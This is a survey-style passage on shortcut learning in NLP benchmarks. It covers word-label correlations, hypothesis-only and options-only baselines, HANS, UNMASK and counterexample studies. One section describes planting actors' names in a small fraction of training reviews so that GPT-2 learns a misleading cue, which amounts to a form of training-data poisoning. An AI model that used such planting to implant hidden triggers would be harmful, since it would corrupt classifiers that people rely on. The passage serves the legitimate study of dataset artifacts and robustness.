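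Eisenstein then considers which correlations are dangerous. He argues that, generally, frequencies vary from one setting to another, while basic facts about what words mean are fairly stable. We can easily imagine a group of reviewers who prefer sushi, which would turn α negative and mislead a classifier that had learned to associate "pizza" with positive reviews, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers who use "delicious" as an insult.

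But the β values are frequencies too. A classifier that looks only at the adjective is right (β+ + β−)/2 of the time, or 90% when both are 0.9. On a site where people negate half the time, it would be right only 50% of the time, even though no word's meaning had changed. A classifier that combined the verb with the adjective would be right on both sites. So Gardner and colleagues have a point about "delicious" even though the word affects the label. Eisenstein acknowledges that a classifier that relies on negation being rare has not achieved competence.

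He concludes that statistics alone can't identify the correlations that threaten robustness. Identifying them also requires knowledge of the task, such as the fact that an actor's name doesn't alter a reviewer's verdict. He recommends looking for words that predict the label but, on a plausible causal account, don't affect it. This is good advice for finding words like "Spielberg", but it helps less with "not", which affects the label and still misleads classifiers.

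### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues deal with "not" by separating two ways in which a feature can affect a label. Let x_i be the feature in question, x_−i the rest of the text, and Y(X_i = x_i) the label the text would have if the feature took that value. The probability of necessity is

PN = p( Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y ).

In words, take an example that has the feature and the label y, replace the feature with something else that fits, and ask how likely the label is to change. The probability of sufficiency is

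PS = p( Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the feature to an example with neither the feature nor the label y would change its label to y. Both probabilities depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

A director's name scores about zero on both, since neither removing it nor adding it changes a review's verdict. There are occasional exceptions. If a review praises a film by comparing it to *Titanic*, changing that title could change the verdict.

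"Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction. To estimate such values, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in replacements in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples are too few to estimate these values precisely, but the gap between negation and punctuation is large enough to be believable.

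Joshi and colleagues give no such estimate for sufficiency and mostly rely on judgement. One of their premises, "The doctor was paid by the actor", entails "The actor paid the doctor" and contradicts "The actor did not pay the doctor". But "The teacher paid the doctor" is neutral given the same premise, and it stays neutral when "not" is added. If entailed and neutral hypotheses are about equally common, the probability of sufficiency for "not" might be near a half. That is well short of sufficient, but it isn't obviously "low", which is how they describe it.

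The formula also leaves out cases where adding a word removes the label, because it counts only examples that don't already have the label. In Eisenstein's toy language, adding "wasn't" to a positive sentence that lacks it always makes the sentence negative, so the word's probability of sufficiency for the negative label is 1. Yet "the pizza wasn't disappointing" is positive. In the ordinary sense, a feature is sufficient only if every text that contains it has the label, whatever else the text says. "Wasn't" is not sufficient in this sense, which is the better one for deciding when a classifier may predict a label from a word.

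With that adjustment, the distinction implies that a robust model should ignore "Spielberg" but must use "not" together with the words it applies to. Joshi and colleagues argue that relying on a word like "not" is a fault only when the model neglects the other features it needs. A model might do this because "not" appeared with one label too often in training, or because it never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative.

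Neither of the simpler rules suits the word "not". Negating a hypothesis can change whether the premise entails it, so a classifier shouldn't be invariant to "not", and there is no general reason why exactly a third of the hypotheses containing it should be contradictions.

### The objections to balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to the every-word definition on practical grounds. They criticize dataset balancing, in which developers add or remove examples until suspicious features no longer predict the label. They argue that light balancing is insufficient, while heavy balancing does serious harm.

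They argue against balancing only single words, using the four phrases from the previous section ("very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good"), in which no single word predicts the label. A classifier can get all four right by memorising the word pairs. It will then be misled by "not very good", because it has learned "very good" as positive, and it will have to guess at "good", which contains no pair. They conclude that removing every spurious correlation requires balancing pairs as well, and then longer phrases.

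There is some evidence that this happens with real data. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training examples to reduce thousands of correlations between single words and labels in natural language inference and duplicate-question detection. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of bias towards the words, and their bias for pairs of words got worse. Dodge and Smith also co-wrote *Competency Problems*.

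None of this contradicts what Gardner and colleagues claimed. They acknowledge that dataset builders may want to control for features more complex than words. Their condition was meant to detect one kind of shortcut, and a dataset can meet it and still contain others. The objection does apply to anyone who assumes that a dataset with no word correlations has no shortcuts.

The case against a lot of balancing starts from the exclusive-or function, or XOR, whose value is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Schwartz and Stanovsky balance the pairs by adding a second copy of each input with the opposite label:

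| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original data, neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. After the addition, every pair of inputs appears with both labels, so the inputs no longer predict the label. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all the signal.

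The proof is correct, but Gardner and colleagues never asked for this. The original XOR table already meets their condition. It is also an extreme case because its inputs are only two items long, so balancing the pairs requires giving identical inputs contradictory labels. If inputs instead have three binary items and the label records whether the number of ones is odd, no single item or pair is informative about the label, but all three items together determine it.

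So it can be possible to balance words without destroying the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a dataset exists for real language and whether any procedure could find it. It would have to contain about as many favourable uses of "worst day ever" as unfavourable ones, which is hard to picture. They also accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation. Their argument is strongest against automatic filtering, in which developers repeatedly discard the examples that are easy for the current model. If the models keep improving, the filter will remove increasingly subtle signals and could eventually remove the ones that matter.

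### Default meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that even successful balancing would be undesirable. Writers leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. The answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" depends on whether the person asking means now, in 2019 or in the first season of *The West Wing*. Without context, a competent reader assumes they mean now. Similarly, people are usually happy to get a gift, although someone might get one they didn't want. If developers balanced these regularities out of the training data, a model would have no default assumptions to use when context is missing.

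This is a good objection to balancing all of a model's training data. It has less force against *Competency Problems*, which calls for balanced data mainly to test understanding. Still, the objection exposes a gap in the paper's idea of understanding, because knowing what a word or a question usually means is part of knowing a language. A test that gives no credit for this knowledge measures only the other parts of knowing a language.

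Defaults can also go wrong in the ways that Gardner and colleagues worry about. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave "Joe Biden" as the sensible answer to the question about the president, which was right in 2022 but became wrong in January 2025. They also tried a sentiment classifier on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer may have been delighted or disappointed, but the classifier called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing its decision each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is. They propose letting models abstain or ask for more information when the text doesn't contain enough to decide. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession,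 where they don't want models to have any default.

### Insufficient features

These objections don't rule out the principle that a classifier should not treat an insufficient feature as sufficient. If a word can occur with several labels, its presence should not determine the label when the rest of the text supports a different one. This principle follows directly from the observation that a competent reader doesn't decide from one word alone, and it doesn't require every word to occur equally often with each label.

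This view also requires less of the training data. Negative reviews containing "amazing" can be rarer than positive ones, as long as they are varied enough for a model to learn what reverses the word's meaning. "Nobody" in SNLI is a problem on this view because it occurs almost exclusively in contradictions, so a model has hardly any examples from which to learn that the word alone doesn't determine the label.

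The rule is too weak for features that are irrelevant to the task. A classifier could follow it and still let "Spielberg" decide the prediction whenever a review was ambiguous, so developers need the stricter requirement of invariance for names like his. They also need the domain knowledge that Eisenstein calls for to decide which features are irrelevant.

The rule allows a classifier that has seen only the fragment "an amazing" to lean towards positive by default, with about as much confidence as the word's use in similar texts supports. If the text continues with "waste of two hours", the classifier has to change its answer.

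## Dataset measurements: word statistics and classifiers shown only part of the input

A quick way to check whether a dataset contains spurious cues to its labels is to train a classifier on only part of each input. Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. For example, whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always answers with the most common label (the majority baseline). If it does better, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label.

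### Judging the hypothesis without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus whose premises include fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

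The cue words suggest how the crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which probably replaced "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones contain added details ("tall", "sad") and reasons ("because"). Contradictions contain negation words. They also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

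Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must be drawing on many cues. Length also helps predict the label: 60% of entailed hypotheses have at most seven words and punctuation marks, while the median for neutral ones is nine. Another pattern can be seen only with the premise, which contains every word of the hypothesis for 8.8% of entailed hypotheses but only 0.2% of the others.

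In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. The table gives test accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where it gives development accuracy.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
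| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Generated by programs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Existing sentences, edited by rule | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% |

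Relative to the baseline, the gain was largest for SNLI (about 101%) and MultiNLI (about 57%), where people wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label. SPR's relative gain was about 32%, though its gain in percentage points was slightly larger than MultiNLI's. In the SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred only in contradictions, and 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions. In MPE, where the network gained nothing, the most skewed words were spread much more evenly across the labels.

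Two of the other gains have different causes. In FN+, a program had swapped words, sometimes producing nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly called entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly called not entailed. In SPR, the network beat the best published result, 80.6%, without seeing a premise. The hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone who knows what the words mean can tell which is true. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, since the knowledge is real even though the example doesn't test inference, but a partial-input score doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

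*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI were the negation words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The hypothesis-only model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

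### Choosing the warrant with "not"

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task contains a claim, a reason and two further statements, called warrants. The task is to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google. In its best run, BERT got 77% of the test items right, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) doubted the result because the task seems to require world knowledge that nobody had supplied.

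When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two warrants, its best run still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items only one warrant contains it, and choosing that warrant is right 61% of the time. In the test set that choice is right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have been using other cues as well. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. The sum is less reliable than it looks because the figures are the best of 20 runs, and some of the extra points could have come from understanding how a reason bears on a warrant.

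Their other experiment is much more convincing. For every test item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a classifier that ignores the claim gets exactly half the items right. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% and reached 53% at best. Unfamiliar claims probably don't explain this, because most of the negated claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset. The experiment shows that the 77% didn't measure argument comprehension. It doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more or better data, since BERT had only 1,210 training items.

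### Small biases in common words

Gardner and colleagues ran their z-test on every word in SNLI. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds their threshold if about 57% of its occurrences are in examples with one label, instead of the expected third. A word that occurs 10,000 times exceeds it at 35.7%.

Many common words had z-scores above the threshold. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, while "there" ranked first for entailment and "near" ranked fifth. Words like these rank far below "nobody" by pointwise mutual information. The biases of these common words make sense given how the workers wrote. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that people often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick", and the instructions' example of an entailed sentence began with "There are".

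The number of flagged words is a poor measure of how biased a dataset is, because the test detects smaller skews as the data grows. It flagged many fewer words in a random 24% sample of SNLI's training data than in the full training set, although both came from the same workers and instructions.

Words slightly skewed toward one label matter only if models respond to them. Gardner and colleagues tested for this response in two relatives of BERT: ALBERT, trained on SNLI, and RoBERTa, trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They took words that occurred at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which its z-score was highest. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probabilities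 it gave the label.

In SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the probability of their label more than the low-scoring words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the effect was probably smaller in RTE because it has about a hundredth of the data, though the models differed too.

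They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same word in a sentence. They used single words because swapping words inside real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. Leaning towards contradiction may also be a sensible default when a model sees only "nobody", and a test without a premise can't show whether the model would change its prediction when given one.

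### Patterns that a program can test

Word counts also miss patterns such as word overlap between two sentences. *UNMASK* searches for a wider range of patterns and tests whether a trained model depends on them. Its language model was given batches of MultiNLI training examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each written as a true-or-false test. Removing duplicates and tests with faulty code left 172.

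The program then runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those whose association with a label is statistically significant in two separate parts of the data. It ranks these patterns and passes on the top ten. To test whether a model relies on a pattern, GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern but should leave the correct label unchanged, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits lower the tested model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

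By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop after edit | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
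| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

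*UNMASK* cites the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. This is true, but the row is weak evidence for it. The 7.4-point drop is well over the minimum, so the pattern presumably failed on statistical significance, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which leaves few examples to edit. The difference between the two models is better evidence, because on the three patterns that only BERT exploited, RoBERTa's drop stayed below three points in all three training runs.

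People audited 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. An edit that reduces word overlap must also add new words, which might lower the model's confidence for other reasons. If a text contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. The drops are therefore upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, *UNMASK* found strong correlations for words such as "excellent" and "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5. But BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, and the average shifts were 0.26 and 0.67 points. *UNMASK* argues that this is because sentiment words express the label itself. The small shifts could also result from how the reviews were edited. An edit that has to remove "excellent" and keep the review positive will usually add other praise or leave other praise in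 place, so even a classifier that only counts favourable words would hardly change its answer. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over "amazing".

By contrast, both models relied on all ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In one BERT run, the edits lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the patterns contained names of religious, racial or sexual groups, and together they covered six of the eight identities the dataset's creators had marked by hand. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information were all insults, so a developer using that ranking would have missed all of those identities.

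*UNMASK* also applies the statistical steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the preference perfectly. In the Focus subset, nine of the top ten patterns involved features other than words, mainly the length and formatting of the rejected answers. Markdown headers were predictive in the factuality subset, and a teacherly opening was predictive in the mathematics subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. The analysis did not include any reward models, so these patterns are artifacts of the benchmark and may or may not be shortcuts in any model. Some may not be spurious, since refusing is often correct in a safety test.

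### Answering without the question

A similar check for multiple-choice tests shows a language model the answer options but not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (science questions), MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). With a few worked examples in the prompt and no special training, the models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. LLaMA-2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag was the only one of the three in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

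To check whether models had memorised the test, Balepur and colleagues gave them each question with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times, so that only a model that had memorised the item could do better than guessing the letter. Scores rose slightly above the baseline in only one case. This makes verbatim memorisation unlikely, though other kinds remain possible.

Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models must have been comparing the options. One way to do this could be to infer the question. When the models were told to guess the question and then answer it, their accuracy was about the same as with the options alone. The researchers examined 43 ARC items in which LLaMA-2 had guessed a question that one of the options answered and had picked the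 right option. In 42% of these, the guess meant the same as the real question, which requires much more than a shallow feature.

Newer models also do well when shown only part of the input. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached high accuracy on popular benchmarks after being trained on the answer options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tests whether models that reason before answering are better at exploiting the options. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question and the options, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. The written reasoning contained both simple shortcuts and more legitimate strategies.

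*BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit meant to distinguish between models using shortcuts in the answer options and models inferring the missing question. In its example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* flags an item if language models choose the right option without seeing the question but guess a different question from the real one. Some flagged items will be lucky guesses, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. An item that a model solves by inferring the question is still a poor test of whether the model can read a question.

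### What high and low scores establish

If a classifier does well when shown only part of the input, the dataset contains cues that a model could use, but a model given the full input doesn't necessarily use them. Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger argued this in the title of their 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Gururangan and colleagues came closer to testing this by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such networks rely heavily on the cues. The 21-point drop fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too. The 72.7% also counts against the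 stronger claim that the networks rely only on the cues. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so a network that gets almost three quarters of them right must be making considerable use of the premise.

A dataset can contain spurious correlations even when partial-input classifiers score poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an altered version of SNLI. They add one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and each pair of letters corresponds to one label. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Each letter occurs equally often with every label, so one letter alone doesn't help predict the label. But a classifier that sees both can label every example correctly using only the letters.

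Real datasets contain milder versions of this. The hypothesis-only network gained nothing on SICK, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found word overlap between the sentences to be among the strong predictors of its labels. In SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one more word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. One of these examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". The most similar training examples were contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person, although one could argue that people do tend to smile for photographs.

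Developers sometimes use partial-input classifiers as a filter while they build a dataset, keeping only the wrong answers that the classifiers mistake for correct ones. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, was filtered this way, and BERT then solved it easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that filtering can make a dataset just hard enough to fool the classifiers used as the filter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies the options-only check to legal multiple-choice benchmarks, and its title describes the same risk.

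## Controlled experiments: planted cues and templated sentences

Researchers can test whether a cue causes a classifier's answers by planting one. They choose a cue irrelevant to the task, add it to training texts with a particular label at a chosen rate, and train a classifier. They then test the classifier on texts in which the cue appears with a different label. If the texts are otherwise unchanged, any loss of accuracy comes from the cue.

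### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced actors' names in some of the training reviews. They put a "good" actor's name into a few positive reviews and a "bad" actor's name into a few negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the whole set and gave it each test review in three versions. The table shows its accuracy.

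| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. Even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a name, and a fifth of those had the opposite label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

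The loss comes from the bad actor's name in particular, not from swapping names as such. One of the trained models classified 83.1% of the positive reviews correctly when they contained a random name and 63.5% when they contained the bad actor's. Eshuijs and colleagues also located part of the process inside the model. In the last layers, a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another, responded to the planted name and pushed the output towards its label. The researchers ran the model on reviews with a random name, but copied in the signals that these heads had received and produced for the bad actor's name. This reproduced 11 of the roughly 19.5 points of lost accuracy.

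An experimenter who plants a cue can set both how common it is and how reliably it goes with a label. Joshi and colleagues, for example, put "!!" at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses in MultiNLI and arranged for 90% of those pairs to be neutral. Such a cue is much simpler than a natural one. "!!" always looks the same and is unrelated to the rest of the sentence, whereas "nobody" changes the meaning of a sentence and tends to occur with other cues. Planting a cue can therefore show that a classifier relies on it, but gives a poor estimate of how much classifiers rely on the cues in real data.

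Researchers can keep the texts natural by selecting them instead of editing them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the training set consisted of 4,038 restaurant reviews that were either positive and mentioned the ambiance or negative and didn't mention it. The test set consisted of another 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. However, selection may also tie other features to the label, such as the words people use when they describe a room.

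### Easy cues and hard features

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a classifier uses a cue or the feature that determines the label depends on the share of training examples that contradict the cue and on how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the cue.

They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's values to someone who already has the texts. The sender transmits the values in blocks and, after each block, trains a classifier on everything sent so far to predict the next values. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, most values are predictable and take few bits to send.

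In the first experiment, each text was a sequence of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. The training set began with 200,000 sequences. Half had both the cue and the intended feature and belonged to one class, and half had neither and belonged to the other. Up to 50% of the sequences were then replaced with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which took about 290 bits to describe, a small LSTM made no errors once 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits, the LSTM kept making errors even when a large part of the data were counterexamples.

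Lovering and colleagues then built 20 datasets of English sentences that a classifier had to label as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one dataset, all the grammatical sentences contained a negation word, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned." A counterexample was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which contains "not" but is ungrammatical because "not" is in the wrong place to allow "ever". For each dataset, the researchers looked for the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. This rate tended to be lower when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, the weakest correlation among the five models. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models ignored the cue even without counterexamples.

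The two quantities in this correlation are not fully independent. For the English sentences, the researchers estimated the extractability of the intended feature from how quickly a model learned to separate the counterexamples from sentences that had both features, and the final test required much the same skill. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause, and suggest training models on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, to see whether its use changes.

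Similar preferences appear in other settings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image models relied on a feature linearly related to the label and neglected a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports such a preference in models trained by reward.

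### HANS: sentences that share all their words

Researchers can't plant word overlap the way they can plant "!!", because changing which words two sentences share usually changes how their meanings are related. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) leaves the training data unchanged and introduces a test, HANS, that a classifier relying on overlap will fail. HANS tests for three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before it.

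| Rule | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

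For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, chosen so that every sentence was plausible. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the resulting 30,000 pairs, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

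McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect classifiers trained on MultiNLI to learn the overlap rule, because 2,158 training examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could use negation as a second shortcut for those examples and still apply the overlap rule elsewhere.

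Four models were trained on MultiNLI: one that ignores word order, one that reads words in sequence, one that uses the grammatical structure, and BERT. All four answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly always right on the entailed pairs but, in most cases, right on less than 10% of the others. BERT did best with some constructions. For example, it recognised 39% of the time that sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" do not entail ones like "The actor saw the doctor". But it was wrong on every pair that only swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

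The sentences are also fairly hard for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with the 92% that other researchers had measured for MultiNLI, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' mistakes were nearly all in the same direction.

### What a few counterexamples can do

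Later pretrained models did better on HANS, and Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They compared HANS with PAWS, a similar test in which models decide whether two questions are paraphrases. One PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. The models in the last column were trained on question pairs from the website Quora instead of on MultiNLI.

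| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Tu and colleagues concluded that these models were learning from rare counterexamples in MultiNLI, rather than using grammar learned in pretraining to handle patterns they had not met in training. They counted 727 pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis but did not entail it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably using a stricter rule.) Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at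 random did no harm. Since 6.4% is far more than 727 pairs, examples with high but incomplete overlap probably help too.

The rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary validation score stops improving will therefore stop too early.

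The Quora data contains 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, which were not enough. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on the two tests, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words versus 9.2 for HANS, and have a more complex structure. This agrees with Lovering and colleagues' finding that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how hard the intended feature is to learn.

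### How much of the HANS failure is overlap?

Joshi and colleagues checked HANS against ordinary data. They took pairs from MultiNLI's development set where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occurred in the premise. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailment pairs.

| Source of the pairs | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| MultiNLI, high overlap | 82.5% | 93.6% |

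Both models scored at least 96% on the entailed pairs in both tests. The HANS results suggest a severe reliance on overlap, while the MultiNLI results suggest a mild one.

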